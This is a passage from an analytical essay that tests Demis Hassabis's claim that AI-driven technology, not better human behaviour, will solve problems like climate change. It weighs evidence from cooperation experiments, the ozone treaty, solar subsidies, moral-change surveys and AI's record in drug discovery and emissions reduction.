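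The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has proposed giving future people a representative, as part of an approach called future design. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, including Saijo, 2016) reports a test of the idea on 180 students in Japan. Groups of three had up to ten minutes to choose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700. If they chose the larger sum, both of the next group's options shrank by 900 yen. In some groups, one member was assigned to negotiate on behalf of later groups but was still paid from the current group's share.

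With such a representative, 21 of 35 groups (60%) made the sustainable choice, compared with 7 of 25 (28%) without one. The researchers used a questionnaire to identify "prosocial" members, who cared about other people's results as well as their own. The effect was greatest in groups with at least one member who was not prosocial. None of the nine such groups without a representative chose the sustainable option, but 13 of the 21 with one did. The representative made up for a lack of generosity, which is close to how the third route is meant to work.

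The evidence is thin, though. Kamijo and colleagues pointed out that the students' own professors had given the instructions, so the students may have tried to do what seemed to be expected, and that participants could see the "future generation" in the waiting room. The 60 decisions also came from only 12 chains, and each group saw what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the decisions were not independent. The team has since tried the method with residents planning the future of Japanese districts, where more is at stake than the few hundred yen in the experiment.

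### The ozone layer and solar power

Outside the laboratory, rules and technology often depend on each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known example. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A country that gave them up on its own would have borne the whole cost and still been harmed by other countries' emissions.

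The treaty at first required countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by only about half. Chemical companies had little reason to sell more expensive substitutes while CFCs were cheap and legal. The treaty created a market for these substitutes, and as they became available, governments could replace the cut with a ban. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, which worked rather like the fine in the flood-wall example. Poorer countries had longer deadlines and later received money to help them switch.

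Every country has now joined the ozone treaty, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to UNEP's *Scientific assessment ozone layer depletion 2022* (2022). The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole over Antarctica was among the smallest in decades, with a maximum loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to the September bulletin of the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). The 2026 hole, however, was the seventh largest by area since 1979. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat attributed its size mainly to unusually strong polar winds and considered the recovery still on track.

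The technological fix for ozone depletion caused a new problem, which countries were able to address through an existing institution. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and their first substitutes, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 countries agreed to reduce them through the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

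The treaty also has a loophole for ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use to make other products. Negotiators expected this use to decline, but it rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that leaks from this use could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

For solar power, individual countries made the rules. In 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high fixed price for 20 years and passed the cost on to electricity customers. Demand for panels grew quickly. Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet it, with support from banks and local governments, and in 2011 China began guaranteeing prices at home too. As manufacturers made more panels, they learned to make them more cheaply.

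The cost of installing solar power fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures reported in Kizhakedath's *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (2026). The world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, and IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) puts China's share at close to two-thirds. The cost of solar electricity has stopped falling for now. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that the average rose from $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $44 in 2025. But solar power in 2024 was already 41% cheaper, on average, than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative, according to IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025).

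IRENA credits the falling costs of renewable energy to innovation, competitive supply chains and economies of scale. It is hard to say how far costs would have fallen without the German and Chinese policies, but the fall would probably have taken longer, because solar power was at first too expensive to attract many buyers. German customers paid for much of the early learning that made panels cheaper for the rest of the world. The law added the cost to their bills, so they did not have to be especially generous, and German politicians also hoped for jobs and a new industry.

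Hassabis could fairly cite solar power as evidence for his view that technology will do more for the climate than collective action. Cheap panels appeal even to countries that would never sign a strict treaty. But panels became cheap partly because of laws, so solar power doesn't show that we must choose between better technology and everything else.

### Who would levy the fine

A defender of Hassabis can accept all this and still object that there is no world government to fine countries, so a treaty can fine only those that agree to it. Suppose the ten neighbours are ten countries. If nine join and pay, the tenth gains 27 by staying out and 20 by joining. Joining leaves it 7 worse off, as paying did before. Building a global institution is therefore itself a collective action problem.

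The countries could agree that the treaty lapses unless all ten join, but this threat is not believable because the other nine would still gain 17 each by continuing without the tenth. The threat becomes believable only when the treaty has four members, who gain 2 each. If one left, the remaining three would lose 1 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its 2. A treaty among four countries can therefore hold together without enforcement. But it produces a total benefit of only 80, most of which goes to the six outsiders, whereas full cooperation would produce 200.

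The voting experiment supports this reply. In another version, three members of each generation had to follow their own vote while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, only 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues compared it to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which they described as only partially binding.

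The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can sometimes get past this obstacle. If members refuse to trade with an outsider, and that trade is worth more than 7 to it, joining becomes the better choice. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from the environmental policy institute IGSD, treats the treaty as proof that people can organise to protect a global commons. They did, but conditions were favourable because a fairly small number of companies made CFCs and substitutes were within reach. Almost every economy depends much more heavily on fossil fuels than it did on CFCs, and a country that refused to trade with every heavy user of coal would seriously harm itself.

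Solar power offers a different way past the obstacle. Germany and China could subsidise panels without global agreement, and the lower price then gave other countries a financial reason to install them. This works only where a few countries are willing to go first and the technology becomes cheaper with use. Nobody has yet managed it for cement or cattle on anything like the same scale.

The reply is also much weaker for some of the other problems on Hassabis's list. National governments can tax, fine and spend, so they can reduce inequality within their borders or widen access to healthcare without waiting for a world government. They may fail because voters disagree or powerful people resist, but these obstacles are different from having no one to enforce a rule.

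The effect on premise 2 depends on what "behaviour" means. If it means character, as most of the 2018 statement suggests, the premise is false, because rules can change what people do while their characters stay the same. Hassabis would then have to rule out better rules as a third option before concluding that only technology is left. If "behaviour" includes institutions, premise 2 is much easier to defend, but premise 3 becomes the stronger claim that people will improve neither their characters nor their rules in time. Hassabis made roughly that claim about climate in 2025, but he has not made a comparable case for the other problems on his list.

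## How fast human behaviour can improve

Premise 3, that human behaviour will not improve enough in time, depends on what "human behaviour" means. It can mean the dispositions people are born with, the values they hold, the social norms they follow, or what they do, and these change at very different speeds.

### Dispositions, values, norms and actions

Inborn dispositions, such as the tendency to care more about one's own children than about strangers, change only as the genes in a population change. Geneticists estimate the shift in one generation by multiplying a trait's heritability, the share of the variation between people that comes from their genes, by how far parents differ on average from the whole population. If generosity had a heritability of 0.4 and parents were 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of spread) more generous than the population average, their children's generation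 would be 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 standard deviations more generous.

At that rate, it would take 25 generations, or about 700 years, for the average person to become more generous than five in six people are today. We also have little reason to think that generous people do in fact have more children. So if Hassabis meant inborn dispositions, which the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu also consider too limited for the modern world, he was surely right that they won't improve any time soon.

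Personal values change faster, partly because younger people replace older ones. If adults live for about 60 years after they turn 18, roughly one adult in 60 is replaced each year. If the new adults are 30 percentage points more likely to hold some view than those they replace, support for it grows by half a point a year, or five points a decade, even if nobody changes their mind.

Social norms are shared expectations about what other people do and approve of. They can survive for centuries and then collapse, since many people follow a norm mainly because others do. Foot-binding lasted for about a thousand years in China and largely died out within a generation or two in the early twentieth century.

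Human behaviour can change overnight. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right. Parliament later ordered the switch anyway, and the whole country changed sides early on 3 September 1967. Drivers could change without becoming better people because each of them had a strong reason to drive on the same side as everyone else.

Hassabis's 2018 list mixes these meanings. Selfishness and generosity are mostly matters of disposition and values, while collaboration is something people do. His pessimism could therefore be justified for selfishness and generosity but not for collaboration.

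### Whether people have become kinder

Laboratory games provide the best long-run record of how people treat strangers. In 2022 Mingliang Yuan, Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 511 American experiments from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants. Some participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Others played a public goods game, which has the same structure as the ten neighbours' flood wall.

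According to Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*, the researchers found that the rate of cooperation rose from 38% to 46%, after they adjusted for differences between the experiments. They had expected a decline, since many people believe that American society has become more individualistic. At a pace of eight points in 61 years, cooperation would take about another 350 years to double.

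Even this small rise may have ended some time ago. The *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* describes tests of whether the trend changed over time. In one version of the researchers' model, cooperation rose from 1968 to 1999 and then levelled off. In another, cooperation did not clearly change in any period. The researchers concluded that the evidence for a change in the trend was weak. The year of the experiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in cooperation. About 93% of the participants were students, although the others cooperated at similar rates.

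In the same analysis, players cooperated more in experiments whose rules let them talk. Talking added about 0.54 to cooperation in the statistical model's units, and each passing year added about 0.005, so talking had about the same effect as a century of the trend. Being able to punish or reward other players had the effect of nearly 80 years. These figures are rough, because the experiments differed in other ways too, but they fit Ostrom's finding that groups do well when they can talk and choose their own fines. Waiting for people to become more cooperative therefore seems a very slow way to increase cooperation.

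In VU Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years*, Paul van Lange, one of the researchers, suggests that cooperation rose because people in large, anonymous cities depend on strangers every day and gradually learn to cooperate with them. Some evidence from China fits this explanation. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined 254 studies from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants, and found a larger rise in cooperation than in the United States over a shorter time. Incomes, cities, higher education and internet use all grew in China over the same period. But almost anything that grew steadily in those years would match the trend, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered, if any did.

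Most people believe that this kind of cooperation has declined, and they tend to think that morals in general have too. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, gathered 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that morals had got worse. The proportion who saw a decline was much the same throughout the 70 years. Surveys of 354,120 people in 59 other countries found similar results.

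Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at survey questions about the present, such as whether people usually try to be helpful, or whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue in the past year. They found 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with almost 4.5 million American respondents between 1965 and 2020. If morals had been declining for decades, the answers should have become steadily worse, but on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers.

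Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people see a decline because they hear more bad news than good about strangers, while their memories of bad events fade faster than their memories of good ones. If so, people should see less decline among their friends, and none before their own birth. Both predictions held in small online experiments. Participants thought the people they knew had improved since 2005, and that the decline in everyone else had begun around the time of their own birth. Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that the illusion may have other causes.

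The study gives good reason to distrust anyone's general impression that people are getting worse, but Hassabis predicted only that they would not get much better. On everyday kindness, the surveys largely support him. Over half a century, Americans became much richer and better educated, but they reported about as much decency from one another at the end as at the beginning.

But the repeated questions mostly concern small acts, such as carrying a stranger's shopping. They are less suited to measuring which groups people think deserve decent treatment, which has changed much more. Even respondents who saw a general decline often made exceptions. In the older polls, 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said the same of gay people.

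### People who underestimate one another

Many people already say they would make a sacrifice to fight climate change. In 2024, Peter Andre and his colleagues published a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. Interviewers asked whether respondents would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said they would, and another 6% said they would give a smaller amount. The survey also found that 89% wanted their government to do more.

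Interviewers also asked respondents to guess what share of their fellow citizens would give the 1%. The average guess was 43%, 26 points too low, and the average was too low in all 125 countries. This matters because many people are willing to contribute only if others do too. Each extra point in a respondent's guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher probability of being willing to give. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the whole error would raise willingness by about 12 points (26 × 0.46). But willingness may instead affect the guess, since generous people may assume that others are like them.

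Promising an interviewer 1% of one's income is easier than paying it. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that researchers in this field routinely compare people's answers with what they do. In an American test of the income question, people who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said no. This suggests that the answers are somewhat informative, but it is far from proof that 69% would pay. French protesters forced their government to abandon a rise in fuel tax in 2018, and voters in Washington State rejected a charge on carbon in both 2016 and 2018. Willingness was also lower in the richest fifth of countries (62%) than in the poorest fifth (78%), although rich countries tend to emit more.

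If people hold back mainly because they underestimate others, a norm could change long before anybody's values do. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a group is needed to start such a change. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each named the face in the same photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a minority of confederates who always used a different one.

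In the five groups where the minority was below 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was between 25% and 31%, at least 72% were. In one pair of groups, the minority failed in one and succeeded in the other with just one more confederate.

A simple calculation suggests why the change is so abrupt. Suppose that people remember their last 12 meetings, which is about what the researchers estimated, and use whichever name came up more often. If 15% of the group use the new name, the probability that someone hears it in at least seven of those 12 meetings is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% use it, the probability is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches then increases the share using the new name, which makes others more likely to switch.

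Centola and colleagues warned that 25% is not a universal figure. Nobody in the experiment cared which name won, whereas people may be deeply attached to an existing norm. Their simulations suggested that the minority would need to be only slightly larger to overcome a bias towards the old convention, but this remains a prediction. The method also works for any cause. The researchers pointed out that governments can plant confederates on social media, and AI tools that change people's opinions could presumably be used for the same purpose more cheaply.

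The experiment also had no collective action problem, because participants always did better by matching their partners. If three of the ten neighbours pay for their sections of the flood wall, a fourth who is selfish still loses 7 by joining them. Tipping can help only with neighbours who are willing to pay once they expect enough others to. The climate survey suggests many people are like this, but a rule would still be needed to make a selfish minority pay.

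### Slavery, smoking and same-sex marriage

Outside the laboratory, large moral and social changes have taken from about twenty years to about two hundred. The table compares three of them.

| Change | Pace | Setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | British campaigners founded a society against the slave trade in 1787. Britain legislated against slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Brazil abolished it in 1888 and Mauritania in 1981. | France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. |
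| Decline of smoking | The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. | In 2024 New Zealand repealed a law that would have banned tobacco sales to anyone born after 2008. |
| Acceptance of same-sex marriage | Support among Americans rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015 and 71% in 2023. | Support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. |

Who had to pay for the change probably explains much of the difference in speed. Slaveholders defended slavery because they stood to lose a fortune. Britain paid its slaveholders £20 million to accept abolition, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. The United States abolished slavery only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

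Smokers benefit from quitting, but tobacco is addictive, and the companies that sold it resisted restrictions for decades. Even so, smoking fell by about three-quarters in 58 years, as health warnings, taxes and bans on smoking indoors changed what people knew and their incentives. Actions and norms changed without smokers having to become less selfish.

Opponents of same-sex marriage lose very little from it, and opinion moved very fast. Generational replacement at half a percentage point a year would have added about 13 points to support between 1996 and 2023. Support rose by 44 points, so unless the generations differed in their views much more than that rate implies, most of the increase came from people who changed their minds. Adults' values can evidently change quickly, which is a serious problem for the view that human behaviour hardly ever improves.

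Three examples can't establish a general rule, and these three are famous partly because they succeeded. Campaigns against eating meat and for general disarmament are also more than a century old, but they have achieved much less. The setbacks are another reason not to be complacent. France had to abolish slavery a second time because the first abolition depended on a government that did not last.

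Climate change resembles slavery more than it does same-sex marriage, because the owners and employees of fossil-fuel companies have a great deal to lose. Time is also short. American support for same-sex marriage took 19 years to grow from 27% to 60%, and countries that want to limit warming have to cut emissions deeply by 2035. But most people say they already favour action on climate change, so meeting that deadline depends much less on changing their minds than on getting their governments to act together.

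### From people to states

Experiments with students and surveys of households cannot show how states will treat one another. Players in the experiments risked small sums, usually against people from their own country, and answered to nobody for the result. A government answers to voters, party members and industries, any of which may punish it for being generous to foreigners. Psychologists have repeatedly found that groups playing a prisoner's dilemma against other groups cooperate less than individuals do. Members of a group distrust the other group, and they can excuse greed as loyalty to their own.

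People may become more cooperative within their own country without any effect on its foreign policy. In laboratory experiments, cooperation among strangers rose in both the United States and China, but since 2018 the two governments have imposed heavy tariffs on each other's goods and restricted each other's access to important technologies and materials.

Hassabis based his 2018 prediction on geopolitics, and much of the recent evidence on relations between states supports him. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026*, produced with McKinsey, combines 41 indicators from 2012 to 2024 with some figures for 2025. Overall cooperation was roughly flat, but cooperation through global institutions weakened badly. By the end of 2024, peacekeeping activity, multilateral resolutions and health aid had each fallen by more than 20% from their 2019 levels. The number of people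 in multilateral peace operations dropped by more than 40% between 2015 and 2024, while the number of conflicts grew. By then, a record 123 million people had been forced from their homes.

Aid is perhaps the closest measure of generosity between countries. It fell by 11% in 2024, according to the World Economic Forum, and continued to fall in 2025, when health aid alone was expected to shrink by another $11 billion. The economist Adrien Fabre told Drilled that most people support redistribution between countries, even in rich countries where they know they would have to pay for it. If he is right, governments have recently been moving away from what their citizens say they want.

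The flat overall score does not necessarily mean that cooperation has held steady, because the barometer measures outcomes as well as acts of cooperation. Its indicators include life expectancy, internet use and the price of lithium-ion batteries, so cheaper batteries raise the score even if governments have made no new agreements. Hassabis could reasonably reply that technology has been hiding a decline in cooperation.

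The barometer also contains evidence against him. Countries are still working together in smaller groups, and 14 of them set up a partnership on trade and investment in September 2025. The flood-wall arithmetic would lead us to expect this, since a treaty among four countries could hold where one among ten could not. Cooperation on climate and nature also increased, with more finance and more trade in clean technology. Hassabis had told Axios in February 2025 that there seemed to be less cooperation on climate, which was more accurate for treaties than for trade.

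Emissions are a harder test, because they show whether cooperation of any kind is working fast enough. Global greenhouse gas emissions rose 2.3% from 2023 to 2024, which Eos describes as more than four times the average annual rate. They reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief. Only 60 parties to the Paris Agreement, which produce 63% of emissions, had submitted new pledges for 2035 when Down To Earth published *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*.

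The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries keep all their pledges, and 2.8°C under current policies. The 2024 report projected 2.6–2.8°C and 3.1°C. But a change of method accounts for 0.1°C of the improvement, and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect in January 2026, cancels another 0.1°C. Annual emissions in 2035 must be 35% lower than in 2019 to keep warming below 2°C, and 55% lower for 1.5°C. UNEP expects warming to pass 1.5°C, very likely within the next decade.

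China's emissions may have peaked in 2025, and Carbon Brief reports that lower emissions elsewhere will probably outweigh the recent reversals in American policy. Projected warming has also fallen a good deal since countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when the policies in place pointed to well over 3°C. So relations between states do improve, but on climate they are improving too slowly to meet the states' own targets.

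"No improvement" is too strong a description of human behaviour, because norms and actions have sometimes changed within a few years. It does fit inborn dispositions and, more or less, everyday kindness. Cooperation among strangers has improved slowly, but change on same-sex marriage has been fast. The evidence best supports the view that people have improved in some important ways, while cooperation between states has stalled and, in peacekeeping and aid, declined. Even that view holds only for roughly the past decade, which is too short to show that states can't do better. They founded the United Nations in 1945, within months of the end of World War II in Europe.

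None of the improvements in these records is close to the exponential improvement Hassabis spoke of. Judged by a lower standard, premise 3 is strongest on climate and other problems that need many governments to act together by a deadline, and much weaker on inequality and healthcare within a country.

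## Whether AI can deliver solutions in time

Premise 4 is that AI can supply the better technology in time and that nothing less can. It could fail because AI finds the solutions too late. It could also fail because people don't use a solution they already have, in which case finding another may not help much. This section starts with disease because Hassabis has done most of his scientific work there.

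### What AlphaFold made easier

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained on about 150,000 known structures, can predict others within seconds, and DeepMind put predictions for some 200 million proteins online for free.

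Protein structure is one of Hassabis's root-node problems. In a conversation published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he gave three tests for whether a problem suits today's AI:

1. The solution lies somewhere in an enormous space of combinations, as a good move does in Go. An average protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes.
2. There is enough data to learn the structure of that space, or a simulator that can generate more.
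3. There is a clear objective to aim at, such as the low-energy state in which a folded protein settles.

Many scientific problems pass these tests, and Hassabis named fusion, weather and materials design as examples. But a problem can pass all three and still be only a small part of what it takes to get a cure to patients.

Hill and Stein measured how far the benefits of AlphaFold had spread, using a database of 570,000 well-studied proteins. Only 8% of these had a known structure before AlphaFold. Because AlphaFold revealed little about those proteins but a great deal about the other 92%, a difference in later research between the two groups is probably due to AlphaFold. Basic research on the newly mapped proteins rose by 15–40% relative to the others, but early-stage drug research did not, as scientists were no more likely to test possible drugs on the newly mapped proteins in the three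 years after the release.

That last result is uncertain, because the data were noisy and drug companies often keep such tests secret. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists need more basic research on these proteins before they can use them as drug targets.

In a study supported by Google DeepMind and published in *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely as other work in structural biology to be cited in clinical articles. But individual researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 saw no such increase in clinical citations, and they published only 2.5% more papers. Innovation Growth Lab, the organisation behind the study, described the effect on applied innovation as "only a moderate and mixed impact" in *AI and science are colliding*.

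### From a protein to a patient

A protein's structure shows where a drug might attach to it. Researchers must still work out whether blocking that protein would help against a disease, and find a molecule that attaches to it and little else. The molecule must also dissolve, reach the right part of the body and do no serious harm. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) cites a warning from John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, that AlphaFold has not "solved" biology or made drug design straightforward.

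Trials on people come next. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on hundreds or thousands of patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rough success rates for the three phases as 70%, 33% and 25–30%. At those rates, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 0.06).

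*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs have so far tended to do better than others in phase 1, but may not keep this advantage in later phases. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate to 90% and changed nothing else, about 8 drugs in 100 would get through. Doubling the phase 2 rate would raise the number to about 13. Many drugs fail in phase 2 because they act on the wrong part of the disease, so understanding diseases better would probably bring greater gains than designing safer molecules.

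Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021, has not yet reached phase 1 trials. In January 2025 he hoped to have a drug in trials by the end of that year. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* that by February 2026 the company was testing cancer drugs in the laboratory and hoped to start human trials by the end of 2026. In mid-November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion and had positive results from preclinical work, which is done before any human trial. Hassabis said the money would help move its first programmes "towards clinical trials".

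Even a company with very accurate predictions can need years to turn them into medicines, so the delay doesn't show that the technology is poor. Early in 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins.

Other companies are further ahead. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and the protein it blocks. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was small and short, but the result was good enough for a phase 3 trial to begin in September 2026.

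Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is even closer to approval. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In two large trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. It may become known as the first AI drug, though its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulations, and their head of research rejects the label. As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI.

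### Ten times the research speed

Suppose a solution takes 30 years to reach the people who need it, of which 10 are research and 20 are testing, approval, building and distribution. If AI makes research ten times faster, the 10 years become 1, and the total falls to 21. With *R* years of research, *D* years of everything else and research that goes *s* times faster, the new total is

*R*/*s* + *D*.

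However large *s* becomes, the total can't fall below *D*. In this example, instant research would save only one more year, while a reform that halved the other 20 years would save ten.

Drugs still take years to test after they are discovered. Testing and review of zasocitinib, identified in 2020, will have taken about seven years. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial gives each of about 320 patients a year of treatment, which faster computers can't shorten, and its main results are due in October 2029.

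This arithmetic could still underestimate AI's effect, because *D* isn't fixed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2024 that trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. With the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 390 patients in each group to detect a small benefit (a fifth of a standard deviation), but only about 100 if the benefit is twice as large. Better drugs would also fail less often, so companies would waste fewer years on drugs that don't work.

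Even an excellent drug needs a large trial to rule out rare harms. If a dangerous side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

### Amodei's limits and slow diffusion

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run in millions of copies. He listed five things that would still limit them:

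1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow and animals take months to age.
2. Data may be missing. Cleverer physicists could not choose between theories without results from a larger particle accelerator.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
4. People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the conduct of governments.
5. Physical laws set limits that no one can break.

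Despite these limits, he guessed that such systems could make 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years. A few discoveries, such as gene editing, drive most of the progress in biology, and he thinks clever researchers could often have made them years earlier. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. He expects AI systems to find ways around most of the limits eventually, for example by replacing some animal experiments with work on cells.

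Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to come more slowly. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, making products with them, and the long process in which people adopt those products and reorganise their work. Electricity is the usual precedent. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and owners took decades to rebuild them around many small motors.

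*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the argument that AI's benefits come when people deploy it, however quickly its capabilities grow. It also argues that many of the limits on AI's power should be kept. A drug trial is slow partly because it protects patients, so removing the delay may also remove the protection.

Amodei and the two Princeton researchers both think that people and institutions will slow AI down, but Amodei expects this to matter less in medicine, because people generally use new drugs once they exist. This difference between their views is large over five to ten years.

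The evidence so far supports each of them in part. Narayanan noted that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. People use it much more now. AlphaFold also spread very quickly. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson linked it, directly or through chains of citations, to 550,000 publications by almost two million researchers. It was free, accurate and easy to add to biologists' existing work. Drug development requires cooperation from patients, hospitals and regulators, and has moved much more slowly.

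The drugs now in late trials show how long the steps after design take under current rules. They can't disprove Amodei's forecast, because his 5–10 years begin only when AI as powerful as he describes exists, and companies designed these drugs years ago with far weaker tools.

Some critics think Amodei is too cautious. A commentary on his essay, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts anyone can be confident that vastly more capable AI would be unable to speed up these bottlenecks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that a transformation can start slowly and still be unlike any before it. Both objections are reasonable, but they concern what AI might eventually do, while premise 4 also requires AI to do it by a deadline.

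### Diagnosis, materials and fusion

Medical diagnosis is the closest of the three to widespread use. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29% more cancers than those who worked in the usual way, with 44% fewer readings. Yet hospitals have not needed fewer radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic in the United States uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Radiologists do more than read scans, and a hospital that can read scans more cheaply may order more of them. Earlier detection also helps only patients who can get treatment.

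In materials science, AI now generates candidates much faster than chemists can examine them. In 2023 a DeepMind system called GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A battery company also needs a material that it can make cheaply by the tonne and that still works after thousands of charges.

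Fusion is the furthest from use. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained an AI system to control the magnets that hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, inside an experimental reactor. DeepMind has since begun working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that hopes to open its first power plant in the early 2030s. Besides controlling the plasma, engineers must build reactor walls that survive years of radiation, and the electricity will have to compete with cheap solar power. Even if the company keeps to its schedule, one plant will do almost nothing to reduce global emissions by 2035.

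### AI's effect on emissions

AI could reduce emissions much sooner by improving existing technologies, such as power grids, factories and vehicles. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could save about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, roughly 5% of emissions from energy. It expected data centres, including those that do no AI work, to emit 0.3–0.5 billion tonnes that year. The savings would be about three to five times those emissions.

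The IEA assumed no scientific breakthroughs, so AI could save more than it estimated. But it also assumed that companies and governments would adopt the applications widely, and warned that nothing was under way to ensure this. Without that effort, it thought the savings might be marginal. Data centres will use electricity whether or not the applications are widely adopted.

The economist Nicholas Stern and his colleagues were more optimistic in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They estimated that AI could cut annual emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes by 2035. They put emissions from data centres and AI at 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes. The net saving would therefore be 1.6–5 billion tonnes.

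Nearly all the uncertainty in the estimated emissions savings comes from food. Electricity contributes 1.8 billion tonnes and cars 0.5–0.6 billion, but meat and dairy contribute between 0.9 and 3 billion, depending on how far people switch to alternative proteins. AI may help make plant-based burgers cheaper and tastier, but people must still choose to eat them, so even this estimate of what technology can do depends heavily on behaviour.

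To keep warming below 2°C, the world needs to emit about 20 billion tonnes less per year by 2035 than it does now. Stern estimates that AI's net saving would be roughly 8–25% of that. The comparison is rough because he measured savings against projected emissions rather than today's. Still, it suggests that AI could make a valuable contribution but could not meet the target alone.

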